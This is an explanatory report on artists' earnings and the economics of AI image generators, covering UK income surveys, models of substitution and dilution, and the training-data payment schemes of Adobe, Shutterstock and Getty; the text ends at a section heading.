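# AI Art Platforms and Artists' Income

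## How illustrators and painters earn a living, and how AI image tools make money

An image generator is software that produces a picture from a written description or a reference image. Since 2022 companies have offered generators good enough to supply product pictures, cover art and fan art, and tens of millions of people use them. The companies sell subscriptions to this software, pay for some of the pictures used to train it, and run marketplaces where AI images (pictures made wholly or mainly with an image generator) compete with pictures made by people. Each of these activities moves money towards illustrators and painters or away from them. The effect on each artist depends on how that artist was already earning a living, and few artists live on a single kind of sale.

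### How an illustrator gets paid

Illustrators make pictures for other people's purposes, such as book covers, beer labels and magazine articles. Most of the work comes as commissions, in which a client pays an artist to make a particular work. Creative Boom, a British design magazine, surveyed 403 illustrators for *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026), and 342 explained how they price. Of these, 174 charge a fee for the whole project and 41 charge by the day, although people in the trade often quote day rates. The median day rate in the UK was £350, based on 90 responses.

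Clients pay for both the drawing and a usage licence, which is permission to use the picture for a stated purpose, place and time. A brewery might pay £500 for the drawing and more to print it on bottles in Britain for two years. If it later wants the same picture on posters in Germany, it pays again. One illustrator told Creative Boom that selling the full copyright roughly triples the final fee. She also said she often doesn't charge for the licence, and charges much less than she should, because clients do not understand what they are paying for. Illustrators with an agent also pay a commission, which one respondent put at 30%.

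Besides commissions, artists have smaller sources of income. Stock marketplaces license ready-made pictures from many contributors and pay each a share of the fee, so a drawing can earn money for years after the artist finishes it. On Pixiv, a Japanese site for art in the style of manga and anime, illustrators post pictures for free to gather an audience, then sell monthly subscriptions to extra work or take paid requests. Pixiv keeps 10% of both (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*), so the artist receives about 450 yen of a 500-yen monthly subscription. This income depends on attracting an audience. Artists also sell printed books and prints online or at conventions.

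Some illustrators take salaried jobs in studios, publishing houses and advertising agencies, which pay far better than typical freelance work. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-1013.00*, which uses US government data for 2025, puts the median wage of fine artists, a category that includes painters, sculptors and illustrators, at $55,490. That figure leaves out the self-employed, who make up much of the profession.

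### How a painter gets paid

A painter more often makes the work first and then looks for a buyer, who pays for an object. If a gallery sells the work, it keeps a share. On a £1,000 canvas with an even split, the painter receives £500 and still has to pay for paint, framing and studio rent. The average loan under Own Art, a scheme for buying art in interest-free instalments, is just over £1,000, so that price is realistic for the ordinary end of the UK market. Painters also take commissions, especially for portraits, sell prints of their originals, and teach.

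Jarvis, Barker and Henry (2025) surveyed 271 visual artists about their income in 2024 for *Understanding UK Artists' Livelihoods*. Painting was the most common art form. About half of the artists sold through their own social media accounts, just over four in ten through galleries, and somewhat more than a third by commission. Those who used galleries, commissions or their own websites were more likely to earn above £10,000 than those who relied on social media or fairs. Selling through galleries may raise artists' incomes, or established artists may find it easier to get a gallery, and the survey cannot show which.

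Artists rarely earn a living from selling art alone. In the same survey, 17% of artists sold nothing in 2024, 56% made between £1 and £4,999 from sales, and 13% made more than £15,000. When Jarvis and colleagues included income from teaching, workshops, public commissions and other art-related work, the share earning more than £15,000 rose to 27%.

### What artists earned before and after image generators

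The fullest baseline for artists' earnings in the UK comes from an early 2024 survey by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, for the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which collects royalties on artists' behalf. According to CREATe's *New Report* (2024), artists who spend at least half their working time on art earned a median of £12,500 a year from self-employment, compared with £23,795 for a full-time job at the minimum wage. The Art Newspaper's *UK artists earning as little as £7500 per year says new report* (2024) gives medians of £12,500 for illustrators and about £7,500 for painters. More than 80% of respondents called their income unstable or very unstable. According to ArtsProfessional's *Visual artist earnings down 40% on 2010*, just over half supplement their art with other work, and their median income is still only £17,500.

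These medians are approximate. The researchers asked people to pick an income band and took the midpoint, so "£12,500" means something between £10,000 and £15,000, and "£7,500" something between £5,000 and £10,000. The sample also leans towards established artists, since DACS invited its own members by newsletter and only about 8% of respondents were under 35. Jarvis and colleagues also report a median artistic income of £12,500, but that cannot be right, because 53% of their respondents earned less than £5,000 from all their artistic work.

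CREATe calculates that median self-employed income dropped 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023. The earlier survey in the series, *Copyright contracts and earnings of visual creators*, recorded a median of £15,723 for illustrators in 2009/10, so their income fell even before adjusting for thirteen years of inflation.

Image generators can explain very little of this decline. The 2024 survey covered the tax year from April 2022 to April 2023. Midjourney, one of the best-known generators, came out in July 2022, and NovelAI, the one that mattered most to manga-style artists, came out in October. Amy Thomas and Arthur Ehlinger, who led the research, point to the pandemic and Brexit. Anyone claiming that AI has since cut artists' pay therefore has to separate its effect from a decline that was already steep.

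Hireillo's *State of Illustration* (2025) offers more recent evidence for illustrators. Darren Di Lieto, who founded Hireillo, a directory of freelance illustrators, surveyed about 1,500 illustrators and other creative professionals over several years. According to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025), median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but fell for part-timers, and more respondents took jobs outside illustration. Di Lieto still found that children's publishing was strong and that private commissions, editorial work and prints were holding up.

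Full-time pay rose, but fewer respondents worked full time in 2024 than in 2022, according to downthetubes' *Hireillo's new State of Illustration 2025 report points to decline* (2025). If the lowest earners dropped to part-time work, the median for the remaining full-time workers would rise without anyone getting a raise. The same survey found significantly more people earning less by 2024, which fits this explanation better than a general recovery.

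### What it takes to keep a practice going

Sustaining a creative practice means having enough money and time to keep making work. Money and time need to be counted separately because a second job brings in money but leaves less time for art.

At £350 a day, an income of £12,500 a year amounts to about 36 paid days. This estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different surveys and years, and most illustrators do not bill by the day. Still, it suggests that a shortage of paid work limits the typical illustrator's income more than low day rates do.

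Most of an illustrator's paid days come from routine jobs. An illustrator quoted in New York Cartoons' *You're Not Going Crazy* used to receive steady enquiries about album covers, merchandise and beer labels, but these had dried up over the past year. Suppose an illustrator earns £12,500 from one £4,000 book cover and seventeen routine jobs at £500 each. If eight of the routine jobs disappear, her income falls to £8,500, while her rent and software costs stay the same. Book covers alone don't pay enough to support her for the year, so she takes a job three days a week. When she is next offered a cover with a tight deadline, she has to turn it down.

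Something similar has happened to established illustrators. Among those who spoke to Creative Boom about the 2025 drought in work, Tim Easley took a full-time design job because so little was coming in, Tom Parsons qualified as a teacher, and Nadia Flower took part-time work after more than fifteen years of freelancing, despite having an agent. A magazine article about hard times will naturally feature such cases, but survey figures from Artquest, a London advice service for artists, give a sense of how common they are. Among its respondents, 49% had regular income from their practice in 2022 and 30% in 2024. By then, regular work outside the arts had become the most common source of steady income.

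Artists with low earnings do not always give up their work. Almost 30% of the artists Jarvis and colleagues surveyed lived in households with more than £50,000 a year, and a partner's salary can support an artist through years of poor sales. Artists' income can therefore fall a long way before the number of working artists does, and artists with nobody to support them will tend to leave first.

### Where a payment to an AI platform goes

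**Subscriptions.** NovelAI, owned by the American company Anlatan, charges $10 a month for image generation on demand or $25 for unlimited use, according to Kim and colleagues. The money covers computing, staff and profit, and no artist is paid for the images customers generate. A year of unlimited use costs $300, less than a UK illustrator's median rate for one day. Midjourney sells similar subscriptions. General chatbots such as ChatGPT bundle image-making with writing, coding and search, so nobody can say how much of a chatbot subscription is spending on pictures.

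Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, charges in more ways. Its Firefly service has a free tier that leads to paid plans, and customers can buy packs of credits, each good for a certain amount of use. Adobe (2026) announced in November that Firefly also runs generators from other companies, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, so those companies presumably receive part of some payments.

Adobe is also unusual in publishing figures. It reports annualised recurring revenue, which restates ongoing subscriptions as a yearly sum and differs from booked sales. In June, Adobe (2026) put this figure for Firefly, including its business customers, at close to $300 million. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Adobe revenue rises 13% as its AI subscription business expands* that by September the Firefly app and credit packs had grown another 40% in a quarter, and everything Adobe classes as "AI-first" exceeded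 $650 million. The company's total was $27.5 billion, so AI-first products made up a little over 2%.

The $650 million is a poor measure of the trade in AI images. It includes products unrelated to images, such as an assistant for reading documents, and leaves out AI features inside Photoshop and other established programs. A platform's revenue also does not measure what artists lose, because a $10 subscription might replace a £2,000 commission or nothing.

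**Licensing of training data.** An image generator learns from training data, a vast collection of pictures with captions. Kim and colleagues observe that artists rarely receive anything for the use of their pictures, because developers mostly keep their training data secret and copyright law remains unsettled. Developers that do pay usually deal with whoever controls a large collection, such as a stock marketplace, because they cannot bargain with a million illustrators one by one. The marketplace keeps part of the payment and puts the rest into a contributor fund, which pays artists whose pictures went into the training data.

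Suppose a developer pays $1 million for ten million pictures and the marketplace passes half of it on to the artists. Each picture earns five cents, so an illustrator with 400 pictures receives $20. Actual payments differ, but all such deals divide the money among millions of pictures. An illustrator who sold the full copyright to a client has no claim to a share. Under a usage licence, the client pays again for each new use, but under a training licence the developer pays once or at intervals, however many pictures the generator makes.

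On stock marketplaces, the buyer pays by subscription or by the picture, and the marketplace pays the contributor a royalty. Contributors may upload AI images, so a human illustrator's drawing of a lighthouse competes with thousands of generated ones. Buyers may also generate a lighthouse themselves instead of choosing one from the catalogue. In that case no contributor earns a royalty on the picture, though a contributor fund may pay something for the use of contributors' work in training the AI.

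Adobe sells both stock content and generative AI tools. In March, Adobe (2026) told investors that its traditional stock business had seen "a steeper decline than we expected", and David Wadhwani, who runs its creative products, also spoke of giving customers a choice between stock and generative AI. This amounts to a fairly clear admission that customers are moving from a product that pays royalties to one that mostly does not. However, the decline is for the whole stock business, which includes photographs and video as well as illustration.

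### Five ideas for judging the effect on artists

**Substitution** happens when a buyer uses an AI image instead of paying an artist. If a brewery that used to commission its labels now generates them, an illustrator loses the fee and any usage licence that would have followed. **Market expansion** is new use of pictures by people who would not have paid an artist, such as a home brewer who used to write the name on masking tape. A count of AI images includes both kinds of use, so it is a poor guide to artists' income.

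A platform and its artists can have different interests. Kim and colleagues point out that Pixiv may gain from AI images as long as the images enlarge the total market, even if they draw some attention away from human artists. The artists gain only if the new visitors bring them more business than the AI images take away.

**Crowding out** means that human artists produce less or leave the market because AI images have entered it. It can result from substitution, but it can also happen beforehand, as when an illustrator stops posting because she expects to lose customers.

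**Dilution** means that each work earns less on average because the number of works grows faster than the money spent on them. For example, suppose a marketplace pays $100,000 in royalties on a million pictures, or ten cents a picture. AI uploads then double the catalogue to two million, while royalties rise to $120,000. The average falls to six cents, although the marketplace is paying out more in total. Whether human contributors lose income depends on which pictures buyers choose. If nobody licenses the AI pictures, the average still falls but human artists lose nothing, so a falling average is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm.

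**Difference-in-differences** is a method for separating the effect of AI from everything else that happened at the same time. It compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, less affected one. Suppose illustrators and comic artists each averaged ten jobs a year before an image generator arrived. A year later the illustrators average seven and the comic artists nine. Looking at the illustrators alone, one would blame the generator for three lost jobs. But the comic artists lost one as well, perhaps because publishers were short of money, so the estimated effect is:

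(7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2 jobs a year

The subtraction works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the generator. Researchers usually check whether their trends matched in earlier years. A match supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. The comparison group should also have low exposure, meaning that AI could do few of its tasks. Kim and colleagues choose their groups on Pixiv this way, reasoning that early generators handled single pictures well but struggled to keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next.

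The choice of comparison group can bias the estimate in either direction. If the generator also replaced some comic artists' work, or if displaced illustrators moved into comics and competed for jobs there, AI would have caused part of the comic artists' losses, and the method would understate the harm to illustrators. If clients who gave up on illustration spent the money on comics instead, the method would overstate the harm.

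## What economic theory predicts for artists' income

### When a client stops commissioning

Suppose a brewery needs a label for a new beer and can either commission an illustrator or generate a picture. Call the value of the illustrator's drawing to the brewery H, the value of an AI image A, the illustrator's fee F, and the cost of generating one more image c. The brewery switches to the generator when H − F is smaller than A − c, which is the same as:

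H − A < F − c

A client stops commissioning when the extra value of the human work falls below the fee minus the cost of one more AI image. If a drawing is worth £600 to the brewery, an AI image is worth £250, and the artist's fee is £400, then commissioning the drawing leaves the brewery £200 better off and using the generator leaves it £250 better off. So the brewery switches to AI, even though it values the drawing more than twice as highly.

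The cost c is close to zero because a subscription is a flat payment. The price matters when a client decides whether to subscribe, but after that another image takes only the time to write a description and pick a result. A firm that already pays for a chatbot to draft its emails doesn't have to make that decision. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) model this time as "prompting effort" and find that buyers return to human creators if the effort is high enough.

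The gap H − A is wide for a publisher that needs the same child drawn on thirty pages, or for a company that wants to own its logo. Ownership matters because the US Copyright Office and US courts have refused copyright to AI-generated work. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) reports that prices for AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after one such ruling. The gap is narrow for a picture that people glance at only once, and such jobs take up most of an illustrator's paid days.

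Usage licences let an illustrator earn several times from one drawing, but they also give clients more reason to switch to AI images. If a brewery would pay £400 for a drawing and another £300 to use it on posters in Germany, using an AI generator saves it £700, because there is no extra charge for using an AI image a second time.

An illustrator can respond by lowering her fee. A client with a generator will pay at most H − A + c, which for the brewery is about £350, down from £600. Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, models the effect of such a ceiling on a seller with many buyers. In his model, people who have an AI product can, with some probability, use it to get the equivalent of an artist's work without paying her. He calls this leakage. If the probability is one-third, a buyer who would have paid £600 will now pay at most £400. The artist's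 most profitable response is to cut her price by a third, which keeps the same number of buyers. Her revenue still falls by a third, and counting her clients would not reveal the loss.

The same reasoning extends to a whole market. In a hypothetical market of 100 possible buyers, 30 commission an artist at £400 each, so artists earn £12,000. A company then launches an image generator at £20 for a month's subscription. Six of the 30 clients switch to it because the extra value of a commission no longer justifies the fee, and 40 people who had never hired an artist also subscribe. The number of buyers with a picture rises from 30 to 70, and the company earns £920. Artists keep 24 clients and earn £9,600, a loss of £2,400 or 20%.

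The artists could have earned more by cutting fees only for the six clients who left. If those six would have stayed for £300, charging them that and the rest £400 would bring in £11,400, though this is £600 less than before for the same thirty jobs. Charging everyone £300 would bring in £9,000, which is less than letting the six go. Some illustrators can charge clients different fees because they quote for each job separately, but they have to guess which clients are about to leave.

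### When AI images enter a marketplace

A stock marketplace usually charges the same price for every picture, so competition reduces how often each picture sells rather than its price. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) models such a marketplace and studies a real one. On the real platform, a buyer might pay $30 a month for ten pictures, or $3 each. The artist receives 33%, about $1 a picture.

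In the model, each seller can make one picture by hand, make one with a generator, or stay out of the market. Sellers with low drawing costs have high generating costs, and vice versa. Buyers first decide whether the site is worth visiting, based on the average quality and number of its pictures. A buyer who visits looks at one picture at random and buys it if it suits her.

The outcome then depends on how much cheaper AI images are to make and how much better or worse buyers find them on average. Goldberg and Lam plot the cost advantage against the quality difference and divide the graph into regions.

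| AI images compared with human ones | Total sales | Chance that an average picture sells |
|---|---|---|
| Too costly or too poor for anyone to offer | No change | No change |
| Cheaper but much worse (congestion) | Fall, because buyers give up on the site | Falls |
| Cheaper and slightly worse | Rise, because buyers like the wider choice | Falls |
| Much cheaper and somewhat better | Rise | Falls, because sellers arrive faster than buyers |
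| Better by more than they are cheaper | Rise | Rises |

Sellers start offering AI images once the cost advantage is large enough, and this threshold separates the top row from the others. The better buyers think AI images are, the lower the threshold. At a larger cost advantage, the market tips and most sellers use generators. At a still larger one, no one sells hand-made pictures. This last outcome is most likely in the bottom row, the only one where the average seller's chances improve, so the sellers who benefit may all be using generators.

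Dilution can lower an artist's income even when a site's total sales grow, as an invented example shows. Suppose a site has 1,000 pictures and makes 200 sales a month, so each picture has a 20% chance of selling. AI uploads then double the catalogue to 2,000 pictures, and sales rise by 40% to 280, so each picture's chance falls to 14%. An artist with 50 pictures used to make ten sales a month and now makes seven. At $1 a sale, her monthly income falls from $10 to $7.

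To get back to ten sales, she needs 72 pictures, or 22 more than she has. Someone with a generator can make 22 pictures in an afternoon, but drawing them might take her weeks. If she adds nothing, the site's sales have to double to 400 for her to sell ten again.

Her loss again depends on which pictures buyers choose. If AI images account for 100 of the 280 sales, human pictures account for the other 180, and she sells nine. If AI images account for only the 80 additional sales, she still sells ten. Goldberg and Lam conclude that the marketplace they studied belongs in the fourth row of the table.

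Unlike buyers in the model, real buyers search by keyword and see ranked results, so an artist with a strong record can do better than the average. Buyers in the model also cannot leave the site and generate the picture themselves. Goldberg and Lam think buyers are less likely to do this on a stock marketplace, where customers are mainly paying for reliable sourcing and clear copyright. If buyers did leave, human artists would lose sales even with no AI images in the catalogue.

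Goldberg and Lam doubt that a marketplace could protect artists by charging different prices for human and AI images. A lower price for AI images would attract buyers to them, and a higher one would encourage people to make more of them.

### Do most AI images replace nothing?

AI companies, including OpenAI, argue that generated works do not substitute for human ones. A common version of the argument is that most AI images do not replace human work, because the people who make them would never have hired an artist.

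This is probably true of images. In the example with 100 buyers, 40 of the 46 subscribers had never paid an artist. If each subscriber makes 50 images, the 2,300 AI images have replaced six commissions, so more than 99% of them replaced nothing. Multiplying the number of images by the usual fee would put artists' losses at £920,000, in a market that was never worth more than £12,000.

But artists' losses depend on how many of their paying clients leave, not on how many other people use the generator. Suppose 400 newcomers had subscribed instead of 40. Former clients would then make up only 1.5% of subscribers instead of 13%, and the argument would look much stronger, but artists would still have lost £2,400. A very large market expansion can therefore hide a serious loss of income.

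To make up for the clients who left, 6 of the 40 newcomers, or 15%, would have to later commission an artist at £400. Some might, such as a home brewer who generates a label for fun, then starts selling his beer and wants something better. Artists could also use generators to sell cheap pictures to the newcomers, but at £30 each they would need 80 jobs to recover £2,400, before paying for their own time. On a marketplace, new buyers who come for AI images may also buy some made by people.

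### Why one artist's pictures are worth so little as training data

Artists could also recover some of their losses by charging for training data, but a developer can usually do without any one artist's work.

Suppose a generator trained on the pictures of 10,000 illustrators earns £10 million a year. Assume it works equally well with any 9,000 of them and can't be sold with fewer. If one illustrator withdraws, the developer loses nothing, so it has no reason to pay her. The same reasoning applies to each of the 10,000, yet if they all withdrew, the developer would have no business. Real generators get worse gradually, but the problem is the same. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes the value of a single work in a large training collection as often close to zero, and argues that it is the collection, or access to it, that has a price.

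A developer's position is stronger still if it can train on pictures without a licence. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about publishers, who may have little bargaining power if the AI industry can forgo licensing. Measuring each person's contribution better would make negotiations clearer, but it would not make the developer depend more on any one person.

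Developers therefore deal with whoever controls a large collection, who often doesn't share the money with the people who made the work. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) finds that 7 of 24 major data deals paid those people. One exception to this pattern is the French newspaper Le Monde, where journalists used their union to win 25% of the revenue.

**Collective licensing.** The illustrators in the example can gain some bargaining power without all joining together. If 1,001 of them withdraw, the developer has only 8,999 left and can't sell its generator. But this works only if the developer has nobody else to ask. If another 5,000 suitable illustrators are willing to license their work, the group needs 6,001 members to have the same effect. Paintings that are out of copyright weaken the group further, as do members who license their work separately. Gans notes a proposal for collecting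 societies like those that gather royalties for musicians. The economist Stanley Besen thinks governments would have to establish these societies.

**Shapley-value shares.** A group that wins a payment has to divide it. Paying each artist what the generator would lose without her doesn't work. If two illustrators draw nearly identical lighthouses, and a generator earns £100 as long as it has learned from at least one of them, removing either illustrator would not reduce its earnings, so both would receive nothing.

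The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Whichever of the two illustrators joins first adds £100, and the other adds nothing. Each is first half of the time, so each receives £50. In general, contributor i receives:

φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of v(S with i) − v(S)

Here S is the group that joined before i, and v is the value of a generator trained on that group's pictures. The shares always add up to the total value. In the example with 10,000 interchangeable illustrators, the Shapley value gives each illustrator £1,000 of the £10 million, before any deduction for the developer's costs and profit.

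Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose paying royalties this way for each generated picture. They set v according to how likely a generator trained only on S would be to produce that picture. To test the idea, they trained a generator on a large collection of paintings that excluded Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then trained it further on different combinations of the four. When a picture resembled one painter's style, that painter received the largest share. When a prompt asked for a blend, the painters in the blend shared the credit. When a picture was unrelated to all four, they received about equal shares.

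Dividing credit among thousands of illustrators who draw in similar styles is much harder than telling Monet from Rembrandt. Four painters make 16 possible combinations, but 20 make more than a million, and in principle the method needs a separate generator trained on each one. Researchers have found shortcuts, but Wang and colleagues still expect their scheme to work best with a few large owners, because very small contributors would receive tiny shares that partly reflect chance. A freelance illustrator, as a very small contributor, would probably still depend on a stock marketplace or collecting society to collect the money and pass it on. Contributors could also try to cheat by padding their collections with AI images or pictures they don't own.

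The Shapley value only divides a payment, so artists still need enough bargaining power to get a large one. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) shows that strong copyright may not be enough, because an AI company that dominates the market for training data can keep the price it pays below the level that would encourage artists to do their best work, even if negotiating with them costs nothing. In the model, the company also prefers typical material, so it underpays the most original artists by the widest margin, which the paper calls the "originality penalty".

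The proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all the artists at once and pays each according to their contribution, using weights related to the Shapley value. Original artists are then better off, provided the intermediary has full information and always acts in their interest. Artists who have had to wait for royalty statements may question both assumptions.

Luo and colleagues find that payment for training data can reduce artists' sales. They model a platform that sells pictures by two creators, one better than the other, alongside images from its own generator. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it has to keep the weaker creator's sales up, or she will leave and take her pictures with her. If it has to share its AI revenue, her share is enough to keep her. The platform then raises the price of human pictures, and buyers move to the generator even though it is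 no better or cheaper than before. The weaker creator's sales fall to zero, but she earns more than she did without the payment.

How far this applies to real artists depends on how much the platform would lose if one of them left. Losing one of two creators does real damage. A marketplace with hundreds of thousands of contributors has little reason to protect any one person's sales in the first place, so payment probably has less of this side effect. Having so many contributors also keeps each payment small. Luo and colleagues find that if the platform weights payments by quality, creators whose pictures contribute little may not earn enough to stay.

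### What lower income does to later work

The analysis so far has assumed that the amount and quality of artists' work stay the same. In Gans's model, artists choose how much to invest in quality, and they invest less when they expect a lower return. Suppose an artist expects leakage of 50%, meaning a buyer with an AI product has an even chance of getting the equivalent of her work from it. With the simple cost functions Gans uses for illustration, she halves the quality of her work. She also earns half as much for any given level of quality, so her profit falls to a quarter of what it was.

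Gans assumes that developers can't negotiate with so many artists, and compares two rules. Under one, developers train on everything for free. Under the other, artists can sue for damages so large that developers avoid their work altogether. Free training produces the greater total benefit when:

γ > ρ² / (2(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the expected leakage, and γ measures how much good human work reduces the cost of building a good generator. Free training is better if γ is above 0.025 when leakage is 20%, above 0.25 when it is 50%, and above 1.6 when it is 80%. The more a generator competes with artists, the more their work must reduce the cost of building it to justify free training.

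However, the total combines the benefits to artists, buyers and the AI company, so at 50% leakage, free training can be the best rule overall even while artists' profits fall by three-quarters. Gans finds that copyright protection gives the better result for generators that use few enough works to make negotiation practical.

Gans prefers a third rule for large generators. Developers could train on everything but would have to compensate any artist whose losses exceeded a set threshold. This keeps the training data available and restores much of the artist's reason to invest, provided the AI company earns enough to pay. However, the artist has to know what she has lost. If a brewery stops hiring her, she can't easily prove that it switched to a generator, let alone that her own pictures helped to train it.

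Copyright is also likely to protect artists less than the model implies. Gans assumes that when developers can't train on an artist's work, they don't compete with her. In practice, her client can use a generator trained on other people's pictures.

Yang and Zhang model the effects over two periods. People differ in skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, and in each period they choose whether to make a work by hand, make one with a generator, or make nothing. Work by hand costs more. Generated work depends partly on the quality of the generator and earns less because copyright protects it less.

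With the values Yang and Zhang use in their illustrations, the more skilled half of people work by hand when there is no generator, and the rest make nothing. With a free generator of quality 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect, only the top 26% work by hand and everyone else uses the generator. At quality 0.8, the share working by hand falls to 7%. If AI images had the same copyright protection as human work, nobody in the model would work by hand even at quality 0.4. US law currently denies AI images protection, although Chinese courts have granted it in some cases.

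Yang and Zhang nevertheless find that creators' total income rises as generators improve. This offers illustrators limited reassurance, because the total includes people who use generators and the model omits the main ways artists lose money in the other models. In Yang and Zhang's model, each work earns money according to its quality, however many others are on sale, so generators can't take clients from someone who draws by hand or crowd her out of a catalogue.

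Yang and Zhang assume that only good human work can improve a generator, since studies have found that training on AI output makes generators worse. In their model, free training gives the best results when there is plenty of unused older work, because the company doesn't need anything new. If the older work runs out, free training backfires because artists receive nothing for it, so fewer of them work by hand and the company has less human work to train its next generator on.

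A training fee can prevent this, but it has to be substantial. In the same illustration, a good human picture earns its maker 0.6 from buyers. If the AI company also buys every such picture for training at 0.1 each, the share of people who work by hand rises from 26% to about 40%. If it pays 0.001 instead, the share rises by less than a fifth of a percentage point. If the fee is too high, the company stops buying and artists are no better off than they were without a fee, so Yang and Zhang find that a moderate fee works best when data are scarce.

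Yang and Zhang give video as an example of plentiful training data and text as an example of scarce data. Still images could fit either case, and developers may find ways to improve generators without new human pictures. Yang and Zhang acknowledge that user feedback can help, but they leave it out of their model.

Dai and colleagues describe a "curse of precision", in which artists rely more on a good generator and their pictures become more alike. A company that trains on those pictures may end up with a worse generator, even if it constantly buys new work from people.

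If these feedback effects are real, they will affect AI companies much later than artists. An illustrator loses income as soon as her clients switch, but a developer has a reason to pay for new pictures only when it starts to run out of them. By then, some of the artists who could have made those pictures will have retrained for other work.

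## What licensing schemes have paid artists for training data

A few companies already pay artists for training data, although they are under little pressure to do so. Adobe, Shutterstock and Getty Images run large stock image marketplaces, use the pictures to build image generators or sell them to developers, and share some of the money with contributors. Kapwing, a video-editing software company, tried paying artists a royalty whenever customers generated images in their style. Most payments that contributors have disclosed are smaller than the fee for one routine illustration.

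### Adobe's yearly bonus

Adobe trained the first commercial version of Firefly on Adobe Stock pictures, along with openly licensed and out-of-copyright work. It has paid contributors a bonus every September since 2023. Adobe paid the latest bonus on 17 September 2026 to everyone whose photos, illustrations, videos or AI images it had considered for training in the year to June. The amount depends on how many of those files a contributor had and how many times they were licensed in the same twelve months. In *Announcing bonus payment for Adobe Firefly training*, Hayward (2023) explained that licences counted for more than files when the scheme began.

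That weighting gives larger bonuses to illustrators whose pictures sell. But if buyers generate pictures with Firefly instead of licensing an illustrator's work, her bonus shrinks along with her royalties.

Adobe doesn't publish the rate per file or per licence, the total it pays out, or the number of people who receive a bonus. On the company's forum, one contributor reported $65 in 2023 and another reported $1 in 2024 for a portfolio of more than 25,000 AI images, but two people who chose to post may not be typical. The withdrawal rules are better evidence. Contributors normally need a balance of $25 to withdraw money, but Adobe lowers the minimum to $1 for three months for anyone who gets a bonus, which suggests that many bonuses are under $25.

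Adobe says its contributor agreement already permits training, so the bonus is discretionary, and the company won't discuss future payments. Contributors cannot opt out. When Adobe (2024) confirmed this on its forum, the contributor who had asked replied that they would move their pictures to Shutterstock.

Because the total paid in bonuses isn't public, nobody outside Adobe can calculate what fraction of Firefly's revenue reaches artists. Contributors of AI images also qualify for bonuses, so if Adobe fixes the total in advance, their share leaves less for people who draw.

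### Shutterstock's share of data sales

Shutterstock publishes more of its formula. It licenses collections of pictures and captions to companies that train AI and puts the artists' share into a Contributor Fund. Under its terms, contributors receive an average of 20% of the revenue from these licences, divided according to how much of each person's content is in the collection. Popularity makes no difference, so a contributor with 10,000 little-known pictures in a collection earns more than one with 100 popular ones. Money from downloads of images made with Shutterstock's own AI tools goes into the same fund.

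Since January 2023, contributors have been able to opt out of having their work included in future training data collections, but Shutterstock had already been selling such collections for about eighteen months. Shutterstock reports that about 1% have opted out. Many of the rest may be content with the arrangement, but some may not know about the setting or may have stopped using their accounts years ago.

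The German stock photographer Robert Kneschke calculated a median payment of $0.0069 per image from his own data, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). He multiplied this by the 615 million images in Shutterstock's library to estimate a total of $4.24 million, which assumes that Shutterstock sold every image and paid about the same for each. PhotographyTalk gives a similar average of $0.0078 per image. At either rate, an illustrator with 400 pictures would get about $3.

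Shutterstock's income from these deals has been far larger. RightsTech's *The Silent Collapse* (2025) puts its AI licensing revenue at $104 million, with a forecast of $250 million by 2027. Contributors' 20% share of the $104 million would be $20.8 million, or 3.4 cents per image if spread evenly over 615 million images. At that rate, a contributor with 400 pictures would receive less than $14.

The revenue has also become unreliable. Shutterstock (2026) reported $203.3 million for 2025 from a division that combines data licensing with advertising distribution and other services. Contributors' share would have been about $41 million if all of that had come from data licences, so the actual amount was lower. In the third quarter of 2026 the division's revenue was $15.8 million, 76% less than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026).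 Its revenue for the first nine months fell to about $93 million, from about $173 million in the same months of 2025. Shutterstock (2026) warns that quarterly figures depend on when it delivers data to customers, but a drop of nearly half over nine months is hard to explain by timing alone.

The fund should have at least one large customer until 2029, because Shutterstock signed a six-year agreement with OpenAI in July 2023. Ordinary royalties are also under pressure, as paid downloads fell to 90.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 from 111.7 million a year earlier.

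### Getty's continuing share

Getty Images launched its image generator with the chipmaker NVIDIA in September 2023. The generator is trained only on Getty's creative library, which AIwire (2025) puts at about 200 million images. Getty promised to compensate contributors for any of their content in the training set and to keep generated images out of its catalogue, where they would compete with human work.

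A Getty executive told AIwire that contributors receive a percentage of the revenue from Getty's image generator for as long as it earns money. In theory this is better for artists than a one-off fee for training data, because the payment grows as the generator is used more. According to Gizmodo, Getty divides the money once a year, based on how many files each contributor has uploaded and how much those files earn through ordinary licensing. A contributor who objects to this arrangement has to leave Getty.

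Getty has not disclosed the percentage or the amounts paid. Alex (2024), a stock photographer who blogs about the business, had received training payments from Adobe, Shutterstock and another marketplace, Pond5, but nothing from Getty more than a year after the launch. A reader later commented that the money had arrived and was "just pennies", though a single anonymous comment is weak evidence.

On 21 October 2026 Getty filed for bankruptcy protection in the US, with a plan to cut more than $500 million from its debt of about $1.46 billion. Contributors should not lose royalties if the plan works, because Getty has asked the court to let it keep paying them as usual. The hearing on the plan is set for 14 December. As Rijo (2026) notes in *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*, Getty would become a private company under the plan and stop filing public accounts, so artists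 would find it even harder to check what their share should be.

### A royalty for each use of an artist's style

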